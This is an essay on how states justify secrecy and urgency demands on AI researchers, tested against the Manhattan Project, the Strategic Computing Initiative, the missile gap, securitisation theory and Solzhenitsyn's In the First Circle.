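# Secrecy and urgency as justifications for state-directed AI programmes and their demands on researchers

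## What states ask of AI researchers, and the two arguments they give

Anyone who wants to see classified information in the United States must first sign a secrecy agreement, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Standard Form 312* (2013). The agreement binds signers while they have access "and at all times thereafter", unless the government releases them in writing.

Governments ask several things of people in state-directed programmes, including silence. A state-directed programme is technical work that a government runs, pays for, or steers by law or pressure, including work inside private companies. The atomic bomb project of the Second World War set the pattern for many of these demands. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too, and officials defend them by arguing that rivals must not learn what the researchers know and that the work cannot wait.

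### The demands and their legal forms

Most of the demands draw on three practices of government secrecy. Classification means that a government formally marks information as secret and sets penalties for disclosing it. A security clearance is permission to see such information, which a government grants after investigating a person's background. Compartmentalisation divides the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires.

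According to ATO Pathways' *Non-Disclosure Agreement*, the US Defense Department lets people see classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed Form 312, and need the information for an authorised government task. The official briefing text reproduced in The Black Vault's *classified information agreements* covers employees of contractors, licensees and grantees as well as government employees, so a university group on a grant can come under the same rules.

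| Demand | What the researcher does or gives up | Usual legal or contractual form |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Tells outsiders nothing about the work, often for life | Secrecy agreement; prepublication review (a duty to submit writing to a government body first); confidentiality clause in a private contract |
| Vetting | Opens his or her past, finances and foreign contacts to investigators | Background investigation for a clearance; in private firms, the employer's own screening |
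| Restricted access to colleagues' work | Sees only what the task requires | Need-to-know rules and access lists |
| Limits on travel and employment | Reports trips abroad or asks leave for them; stays away from certain employers | Duties attached to a clearance; non-compete clauses; at the hardest, an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave the country |
| Relocation | Moves to a secure site, or works only inside one | Condition of the post |
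| Continued service | Stays until the project ends | Notice periods and retention pay; in wartime, conscription or labour controls |
| Acceptance of military uses | Carries on when armed forces become a customer | Contract between the government and the employer, to which the researcher is not a party |

The same demand can be mild or severe. Travel limits range from having to fill in a form before a holiday to the controls China has placed on some of its AI researchers since 2025.

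The forms also differ in whether the researcher agreed. A person who signs Form 312 has consented, at least formally, and could have turned the job down. US atomic energy law, by contrast, makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it (lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine), so it can silence a scientist who never worked for the government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take that law as a model for classifying AI research. They concede that the main obstacle is that such a scheme would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has spoken. US courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

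*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out two of the strictest demands in the table. High-risk researchers would submit their results to a verification authority before publication, and states could require them to work in the secure rooms that governments use for their most sensitive secrets. These demands are meant to enforce limits on AI research. States usually justify such demands by citing a race, but the same demands can serve equally well to stop one, so a researcher who faces them has to ask what they are for.

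Companies often already impose much of the silence that a state might want from AI researchers, and their contracts can reach as far as the state's form does. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* described a clause that bars some staff of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Google said that it had dropped the post-employment part for new hires, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against leavers, but existing contracts did not change. British law voids any such term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a danger to health and safety. One employee replied that a clause nobody can enforce still intimidates people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that commercial interest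 also keeps a growing share of algorithmic insights unpublished.

### Laboratory, contractor, company

How a state makes demands of researchers depends on who employs them. In a government laboratory, the state sets the terms of employment directly, including the security clearance, work site and secrecy agreement. A contractor's staff face the same demands through their employer, which has promised the government that they will comply and could lose the contract if they don't.

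A state may put pressure on a private firm that has promised it nothing. On 12 June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to close access to its two most powerful AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report that draws on AFP, describes this as the first time Washington had used export controls to take a frontier model out of service. The government later let a limited circle of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July. OpenAI then agreed to give customers access to GPT-5.6 only after the government had checked each one. These measures applied to the companies and their customers. The researchers who built the models received no order that they could accept or refuse, but the state still changed what happened to their work.

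Something like the security clearance system may also spread to firms whose staff have never applied for a government job. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, includes personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Such vetting is not among the agenda's ten most important priorities.

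### The two arguments, premise by premise

Officials rarely spell the arguments out. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, gave short versions of both in an October 2026 television interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are "realities", and he said of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, "We need to stay ahead of them."

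Written out in full, the secrecy argument runs:

1. The researchers' work yields knowledge that would help a rival or enemy to do serious harm.
2. The rival does not have this knowledge and would not soon reach it alone.
3. The restrictions would in fact keep it from the rival.
4. The harm they prevent outweighs what they cost the researchers, the science and the public.

Therefore the researchers must accept the restrictions.

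The urgency argument, with the numbering carried on, runs:

5. A rival is working towards the same capability and may get there first.
6. Great harm would follow if it did.
7. What the state demands of the researchers would speed the programme up by enough to matter.
8. Time is too short to check premises 5 to 7, or to look for a gentler course, before acting.

Therefore the researchers must accept the demands now.

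(Even if every premise is true, it takes a further step to get from "this would be useful" to "this person owes it", and that step belongs to ethics.)

The physicists of 1940 are about the best example in favour of the secrecy argument. Mark and Scher recount how scientists, reportedly led by the Hungarian Leo Szilard, voluntarily held back papers for fear of a German bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong result, and turned to heavy water, of which they never obtained enough. The knowledge mattered, Germany lacked it, and secrecy kept it from them. But this was only one measured property of one material. The foundational physics of the bomb had been in print for years, so premise 2 was false for that part of the subject.

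Theft cases in AI give premise 1 some support. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a US court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. Clayton cited the second case, though he did not call it state-sponsored. An advocacy group, Humans First, wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies for such reasons. Whether the cases support premise 3 depends on the restriction. Better vetting might stop a thief, but banning the thief's colleagues from giving conference talks would not, so defending such a ban requires other evidence.

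The urgency argument relies heavily on a comparison with the nuclear arms race, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, but that it could contain an arms race in military applications. This matters most for premise 6, because coming second might be fatal if the race is for an atomic bomb but means lost sales if it is for a better medical or office system. Anyone who makes the urgency argument therefore has to specify what the race is for.

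Premise 8 also has critics. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) draws on earlier studies of technology hype to argue that hype creates the illusion of a rapidly closing window and presses people to act before it shuts. The paper is theoretical and based on what promoters of human-level AI have said and written. It can show who gains from the deadline, which is a reason to ask for proof, but a deadline may be real even when somebody profits from it. The same caution applies to a contractor's warning that "inaction is in and of itself risky", which a manager at Accenture Federal Services gave in ChinaTalk's interview *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*. The company works on the US Energy Department's AI programme for science and sponsored the episode.

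### How each argument protects the other

Testing premise 5 requires knowing how far the rival has got, and testing premise 7 requires knowing how much faster the programme runs because of the demand. That evidence is in intelligence reports and internal results, which the state withholds from outsiders on grounds of secrecy and from most of the programme's own staff through compartmentalisation. If a researcher then proposes waiting until someone has checked, the state can cite urgency as a reason to refuse (premise 8).

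American policy in 2026 combines secrecy and urgency. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced AI models by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* attributes the administration's push for AI development to the belief that the country must outpace China. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and it is still unclear which models it covers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that by November the government's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

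Officials can have good reasons to withhold a test, since its details might help an attacker, and a claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true. But outsiders then have little basis for judging the claim beyond the official's word and whether similar claims have proved true in the past.

### An earlier race: the Strategic Computing Initiative

One such claim dates from 1983. Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project, a very large public investment in computing and AI, and the US government saw it as a challenge to American technological dominance, as it had seen the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. The Defense Department responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan under its research agency DARPA to build machines that would see, hear, speak and think like a human. The initiative cost about $1 billion. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions, half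 in industry and half in universities and government laboratories.

By the late 1980s it was plain that the machines would not arrive on schedule. Jack Schwarz, who took over the DARPA office in charge in 1987, did not believe that AI was "the next wave" and cut its funding deeply. Japan did not produce a thinking machine in those years either. Premise 5 was right that a rival was trying to build one but badly wrong about how close anyone was, so premise 6 was never tested.

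The initiative argued from urgency, but with far less secrecy than the bomb project. Engineers on its self-driving vehicle, for instance, described their vision system in an open journal in 1988. This openness probably made the error easier to find, since people outside the programme could judge how far the machines fell short of the plan. The work still had military results, and some of the researchers who joined to keep up with Japanese industry had helped to supply an army. By 1995, DART, a logistics planner introduced in 1991, had saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous thirty years.

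### Securitisation

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the step that turns a foreign computer project into a threat to the nation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone successfully presents it as an urgent threat to survival, and measures outside the normal rules then become acceptable. The speaker, or "securitising actor", is usually a person with authority, such as a minister or a general. The "referent object" is what the speaker says is threatened. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or the climate. An audience, such as the public or other members of the elite, has to accept the claim. Until it does, the claim is only a "securitising move".

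John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, made such a move in the summer of 2026. Antipov reports that, at a conference held by the cloud-computing company AWS in Washington, Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most powerful AI models to digital nuclear weapons and said that they already affected national and economic security. The speaker and the referent object are easy to identify, but the order of events fits securitisation theory less well, because the government had acted against Anthropic more than two weeks earlier and the speech defended a measure already in force. McDonald (2008) had objected in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* that the theory focuses too narrowly on the speech of dominant actors and the moment of intervention. Standard Form 312 supports his objection, since people sign it as routine paperwork without any speech.

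Companies also appeal to national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the language of national security throughout the major AI firms' submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan, and Amazon used it to argue for open markets. The paper criticises this framing for turning policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Countries also differ in what they say is under threat. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the Chinese state treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive, state-centred regulation.

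When a state makes demands on AI researchers, the audience it must persuade includes the researchers themselves, because in most countries they can still resign. Not all of them are persuaded. CBS News reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whether the threat is real is a separate question. Some critics of securitisation theory want governments to securitise climate change because they think that danger is grave enough.

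### What fiction can show

Novels and scenarios about secret programmes can show how the two arguments affect a scientist, including which demand comes first, what doubts he puts off until after the test, and what he stops telling his wife. Official records seldom preserve such details. Fiction cannot show that the events happened or how often such things happen. It also cannot support premises 5 and 6, because the author decides how near the rival is and what happens if the rival wins. Readers of a novel know this, but they are more easily misled by what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", the imagined futures in scenarios, prototypes and technical documents that people do not recognise as fiction because they carry the authority of science. A forecast with specific dates may turn out right, but until then, however well it tells the story, it supports premise 5 only as far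 as its data and reasoning do.

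## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1954

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. People who call for a state effort to build advanced AI often name it as their model. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command that September. At its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people. A much smaller group designed the bombs at Los Alamos, a remote New Mexico laboratory directed by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The army asked a great deal of these scientists, but a fellow scientist had been the first to demand silence.

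### Szilard's attempt at a voluntary secret

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another atom, and the release of energy would multiply very fast. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* explains that British physicists suspected he was after money and thought the scheme unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind.

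In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The next question was whether the split released new neutrons, and he wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, replied "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi told him that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

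Szilard and his friends worked out a plan that would have required little sacrifice from authors. They would send papers to the journals as usual, so that each discovery had a date, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in. Fermi disliked the whole idea but agreed to abide by a majority vote.

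The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. When none came for weeks, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons. When the cable finally came, they turned the plan down. According to Weart, Joliot believed in open science and feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also doubted that copies passing among four countries would stay out of Germany.

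Columbia then published too, partly because Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and wrongly concluded that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told the physicist, who had promised to keep quiet.

A year later, with Europe at war, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete. The results they withheld in spring 1940 included the graphite measurement, the discovery that reactors could make plutonium, which led to the Nagasaki bomb, and the finding that enough uranium-235 could be isolated for an explosive, which led to the Hiroshima bomb. Secrecy could do much less to protect the idea of the reactor itself, because groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked it out within months of one another. The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that prominent names had vanished from the international journals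 and inferred that the Americans had a programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, commissioned a study of Szilard as a precedent. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), judges that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

### What the army asked

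Under Szilard's plan, physicists in four countries could still have read and checked one another's work. Groves wanted much tighter limits and called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security".

The scientists resisted some of this. Groves first planned to make them army officers, but Rabi and another physicist, Robert Bacher, objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian. Oppenheimer then set up a weekly colloquium at which scientific staff could hear about problems across the whole laboratory. Groves thought it a security risk, but the scientists answered that they could not solve problems they had never heard of. He gave way, but kept the barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites. The physicist Joseph Rotblat also sat on a fortnightly council of section heads. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled that explosive lenses were far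 from his own field and that he had followed the work on them only because Oppenheimer summarised it at the council.

*Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman's 1976 memoir, describes other rules for daily life from the position of a junior physicist. Staff leaving Princeton for New Mexico were told to buy their train tickets somewhere else, because a run on tickets to Albuquerque at such a small station would attract attention. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went by the name Nicholas Baker. Interrogators woke one young member of Feynman's group in the middle of the night and questioned him under bright lights about his father's supposed communism.

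The government had no legal right to censor mail inside the United States, so the laboratory had its staff agree to censorship voluntarily. They left their outgoing letters unsealed and allowed censors to open the incoming ones. They could complain about the administration, even to a senator, but they could not mention the censorship. Feynman's wife, who was dying of tuberculosis in Albuquerque, wrote that it was hard to write with a censor looking over her shoulder. The censors told Feynman to ask her not to mention censorship, then returned his letter to her because it mentioned censorship. He made a game of the rules and won bets on what he could get through. For most staff, consent was probably less free than the word "voluntary" suggests, since refusing would have meant giving up a job they had moved across the country to take.

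An agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill admitted only British subjects to the joint project. James Chadwick told his friend Rotblat, a Pole who had helped to start the British bomb work, that this was because the Americans trusted the British security service to vet people before naturalising them. Rotblat refused to change nationality. Groves made an exception for him, and agents at Los Alamos later followed him for months. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had passed the British vetting, was already a Soviet spy.

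### What compartmentalisation cost

Secrecy delayed the project before the army became involved. By 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and had sent its findings to Washington. When one of its members, Mark Oliphant, flew over in late August to ask why nothing had happened, he found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had locked the report in his safe and that key American physicists had never seen it.

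A more dangerous failure happened at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. Feynman's account largely supports the common story that workers stored uranium unsafely because nobody had told them what it was. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but even they had no idea how the bomb worked. Army officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. In a solution, Feynman recalled, a hundredth of the amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation.

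The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem by chance. He had insisted on visiting the plant because it kept getting its measurements wrong, and while there he saw workers wheeling about a tank of uranium solution. Feynman followed, and found boxes of material stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman refused, telling him in words Oppenheimer had supplied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned the plant and set up groups to do their own calculations.

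Secrecy created a risk of an accident, but none happened, and the only first-hand account cited here was written thirty years later by a famous storyteller. Still, the episode shows a weakness in any need-to-know rule. Somebody has to decide what each person needs to know, and the officers who decided for Oak Ridge did not know the fact that the staff needed.

Feynman's other example is a group that calculated the bomb's explosive energy on IBM punched-card machines. The army had picked technically gifted young men out of high school, housed them in barracks and told them nothing about what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, Feynman explained the purpose in a lecture, and the group solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They worked at night without supervision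 and invented better methods.

Feynman attributes the entire change to the lecture, but his own account includes other causes. He had just replaced a man who had stopped supervising the group because he was engrossed in making one machine print arctangent tables. The group also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once. The boys devised some of these improvements after they learned the purpose, so the lecture probably deserves a good part of the credit, though nobody can say how much of the ninefold gain it explains.

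### What secrecy failed to stop

Fuchs, a theoretical physicist and committed communist, carried secrets to Santa Fe in the same car he lent his friend Feynman when Feynman's wife was dying. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. He said that the Soviet Union should not face blackmail at a peace conference. The two men independently gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet scientists could be fairly sure that it was not an American trick. In August 1949 they tested their first bomb, a copy of the American one.

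Spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's workforce, and they passed on some 10,000 pages. The historian David Holloway estimates that without them the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the espionage saved any time, given how laboriously Soviet scientists checked what they received, though he accepts that it spared them some uncertainty. On either view, keeping the secret would have delayed the Soviet bomb by a few years at most. The American government also published an official account of the project within a week of Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a general guide.

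A defender of Groves could point out that both men worked at Los Alamos, where he had given way over the colloquium, but a strict need-to-know rule would still have let Fuchs see the plutonium design, because he worked on it. Besides guarding against foreign spies, project security was meant, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, to stop the scientists from seeing the whole project and to keep politicians and the public from learning that it existed. Groves feared that Congress would cut off his budget if it found out about the project, and he succeeded in keeping it secret.

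### The race against Germany

The urgency argument persuaded Feynman in less than an afternoon. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Princeton, came to his room, told him the secret and invited him to a meeting at three o'clock. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis "for about three minutes", then began to think about Hitler and the possibility of Germany getting the bomb first. By four o'clock he had a desk and was calculating. He mentions no evidence that Germany had a serious programme, and it's hard to see how he could have obtained any.

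Germany had able physicists and a uranium project, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against an all-out effort. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. On 17 June 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan for the American plants that cited the fear of a German bomb.

Rotblat began to doubt the fear of a German bomb in 1944, when he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed. He did not believe that Germany, under such strain, could do the same with less. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In the interview four years later, he recalled Groves calling this "one purpose" of the project. The two versions imply rather different things about American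 policy, and Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. Either would have shocked him, because he had joined the project only to deter Hitler.

In October 1944 Chadwick, by then head of the British mission in Washington, told Rotblat that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised the historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed Rotblat, because the Allied mission sent into Europe to find direct evidence reported only later. Rotblat was sure of the date, and added that Chadwick saw high-level intelligence that other people at Los Alamos did not have. They could infer the same from the size of the American effort, but they had less evidence than Rotblat did.

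Rotblat asked to leave the project. The security chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Because the agents had included dates and places, Rotblat could easily show that the conversations they reported were invented. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. Daniel Ellsberg, a later critic of nuclear planning, wrote that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation, but Rotblat mentions no such threat in the interview. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. The secrecy rules had kept his colleagues from learning that the main reason for their urgency no longer existed.

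Both before and long after he left the project, Rotblat asked many of his fellow scientists why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Feynman fits that description. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with teaching him that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". He was harder on himself in a 1981 BBC interview, where he said that he had failed to think again once Germany was beaten.

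Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did ask whether and how the bomb should be used. James Franck, a German refugee, had joined on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used it. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by hiding the basic science or buying up the world's uranium, since other countries would have bombs within a few years. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck Report was right about the arms race. The Soviet Union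 had the bomb in four years, although Groves had expected it to need as long as twenty.

In July Szilard collected 70 signatures, including his own, for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender in detail and refused them, and to weigh the moral question himself. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. It went up through army channels, and Truman did not see it before Hiroshima. Szilard could not lawfully take the argument to the press or Congress because the bomb's existence was secret.

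### Duties that outlasted the war

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made the wartime secrecy permanent. The Act created "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use for power, unless the Commission judged the data safe to publish. The "born secret" doctrine comes from this category, since the law made no exception for private work. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

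The army had demanded silence in order to win a war. Under the Act, the duty had no end date and no named enemy.

Security clearances became the stronger means of controlling scientists who stayed in government work, as Oppenheimer found. In July 1943 Groves had ordered his officers to clear him regardless of what they knew about his communist friends and relatives, because he was essential to the project. After the war Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and in October 1949 the committee he chaired recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Most of its charges concerned his old associations, including a time he lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

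A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and credited him with unusual discretion in keeping secrets. By two votes to one, it still advised against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire. (The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.)

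Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and a government may reasonably want truthful advisers. But officials had known nearly all of this in the 1940s, when they needed him. The difference by 1954 was that they could do without him and he had given unwelcome advice. Other scientists with clearances could conclude that dissent might put their own clearances at risk.

### Belfield's argument and the missile gap

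Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that Szilard and his colleagues had raced when there was no race. By his account, they pressed for a bomb and then built it because they believed that Hitler was close behind, and the main effect was that nuclear weapons arrived perhaps ten years early. Belfield was writing for people who may one day hear the same case for racing to human-level AI. He wanted them to check that a rival is really racing, to be wary when officials stress secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

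His other main case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Ellsberg was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He read secret estimates that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the pension plan, because he didn't expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing, and the American build-up had run years ahead of the Soviet one. Ellsberg later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing", because the secret estimates had convinced him.

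Belfield's causal claims are open to challenge. The best-known part of Szilard's campaign was the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs and led to a small government committee. MIRI finds that this committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, which came in October 1941 after the British findings had finally reached the right people. Belfield's point about participation still holds, because the project could not have succeeded without the scientists' labour, but his figure of ten years is a guess about how peacetime governments would have behaved.

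The more common reply is that nobody could have known at the time. This is convincing for 1939 to 1942. German chemists had discovered fission, a German journal had discussed its possible military use, and a wrong guess might have given the Nazis a monopoly on the bomb. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. Even Rotblat stayed until late 1944, and *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes him explaining that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

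The reply is much weaker for the last months of the war, when the evidence existed but security rules kept it from most of the people it concerned. It barely applies to the missile gap. The US Army and Navy disputed the high figures in the 1950s, but the Air Force's view prevailed. The government classified the correct estimate, which arrived in 1961, above top secret.

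## Cold War novels about scientists in secret state programmes

Ellsberg later described how secret estimates had won him over. Few people who worked in secret programmes have left such a frank account, and several Cold War novelists tried to imagine one. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote about a Soviet prison laboratory where he had worked. Stanisław Lem, who lived in Poland, and D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, wrote about fictional American projects.

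### A telephone for Stalin

Solzhenitsyn's *In the First Circle* takes place over four days in December 1949 at Marfino, a former seminary near Moscow. About three hundred prisoners work there, including engineers, mathematicians and linguists. Marfino is a sharashka, the Russian name for a laboratory inside the prison-camp system where specialist prisoners did secret work for the state in return for better food and gentler treatment.

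The book exists in two versions. According to *In the First Circle*, the Solzhenitsyn Center's guide to the novel, Solzhenitsyn "lightened" the text in the vain hope that Soviet censors would pass it, and this version reached Western readers in 1968. The full text appeared in English only in 2009. The secret that the state wants to protect is different in each version.

In the lightened version of *The First Circle*, Solzhenitsyn (1968) traces the programme to January 1948, when someone suggests to Stalin a telephone that would keep his calls secret even if an enemy intercepted them. Marfino (Mavrino in this translation) is making walkie-talkies for the police at the time, but Stalin asks who cares about burglars and assigns it the telephone instead.

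The engineers try two designs. One team builds a scrambler, which separates a voice into its main frequencies, sends a set of electrical impulses for each, and assembles an artificial voice at the other end. The other team, in a laboratory called Number Seven, clips speech into small groups of impulses and tries to reassemble them well enough for Stalin to recognise the speaker. Neither team has a reliable way of encoding the result, which the telephone needs to be secure.

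The prisoners work twelve to sixteen hours a day. Once a year they may see a relative for half an hour, but they must not mention their work or the prison's location, and a new rule forbids kissing. When a laboratory solves a hard problem, the prisoners closest to the solution get their freedom and a flat in Moscow, and the others get nothing.

Much of the secrecy protects things the rival already has. Number Seven is copying an American design, and the staff number, tie up and lock away American magazines that anyone can buy on a New York news-stand, for fear of American spies. German prisoners of war have wandered in and out of the laboratories while repairing the building, and some have gone home to the West by the time an inmate reports this. The security officer suppresses the report, which would expose his negligence, and makes sure that no laboratory knows what its neighbours are doing,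 so the prisoners lose touch with colleagues down the corridor because of a leak they had nothing to do with.

### How a date becomes an order

Stalin first wants the telephone by 1 January 1949, then thinks for a moment and allows until 1 May. No engineer has told him that either date is possible. His officials miss that deadline and several later ones, and then promise the telephone by New Year 1950. On the night of 24 December 1949, the minister of state security, Viktor Abakumov, summons three of them: his deputy Sevastyanov, General Oskolupov, and Colonel Yakonov, who runs research at Marfino. By the end of the night, there are half a dozen completion dates for the telephone.

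| Who gives the date | The date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin | 1 January 1949, then 1 May 1949 | A moment's thought |
| Abakumov, to Stalin | 1 March 1950 | His officials' promises, plus some months in reserve |
| The three officials, before the meeting | 10 January 1950 | Two freshly painted models that do not yet fully work |
| Yakonov, at the meeting | 1 February 1950 | Panic |
| Pryanchikov, prisoner and engineer on the scrambler | April or May 1950, without the coding | Knowledge of the work |
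| Bobynin, prisoner and engineer in Number Seven | Mid-1950 for a rushed job, perhaps the end of the year for a secure one | Knowledge of the work |

Fear explains most of the difference between the officials' dates and the engineers'. Yakonov has spent six years in prison, and he sees every day what happened to Colonel Mamurin, who ran the ministry's special communications until Stalin heard static on a call to China and told someone to get rid of him. Mamurin is now a prisoner at Marfino, though no court has tried him. Yakonov knows that the telephone will not work by February, but he promises it anyway because he is more afraid of asking for more time than of failing later.

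Abakumov is afraid too. He thinks the three men should have asked for three years at the start, and has forgotten how hard he pressed them. Solzhenitsyn adds that if they had held out against him, he would have held out against Stalin and won them an extra year. Instead, each man passed down a date he had not dared to question. The officials' urgency comes entirely from how the man above them is likely to react. They never mention a foreign rival who might get a secure telephone first.

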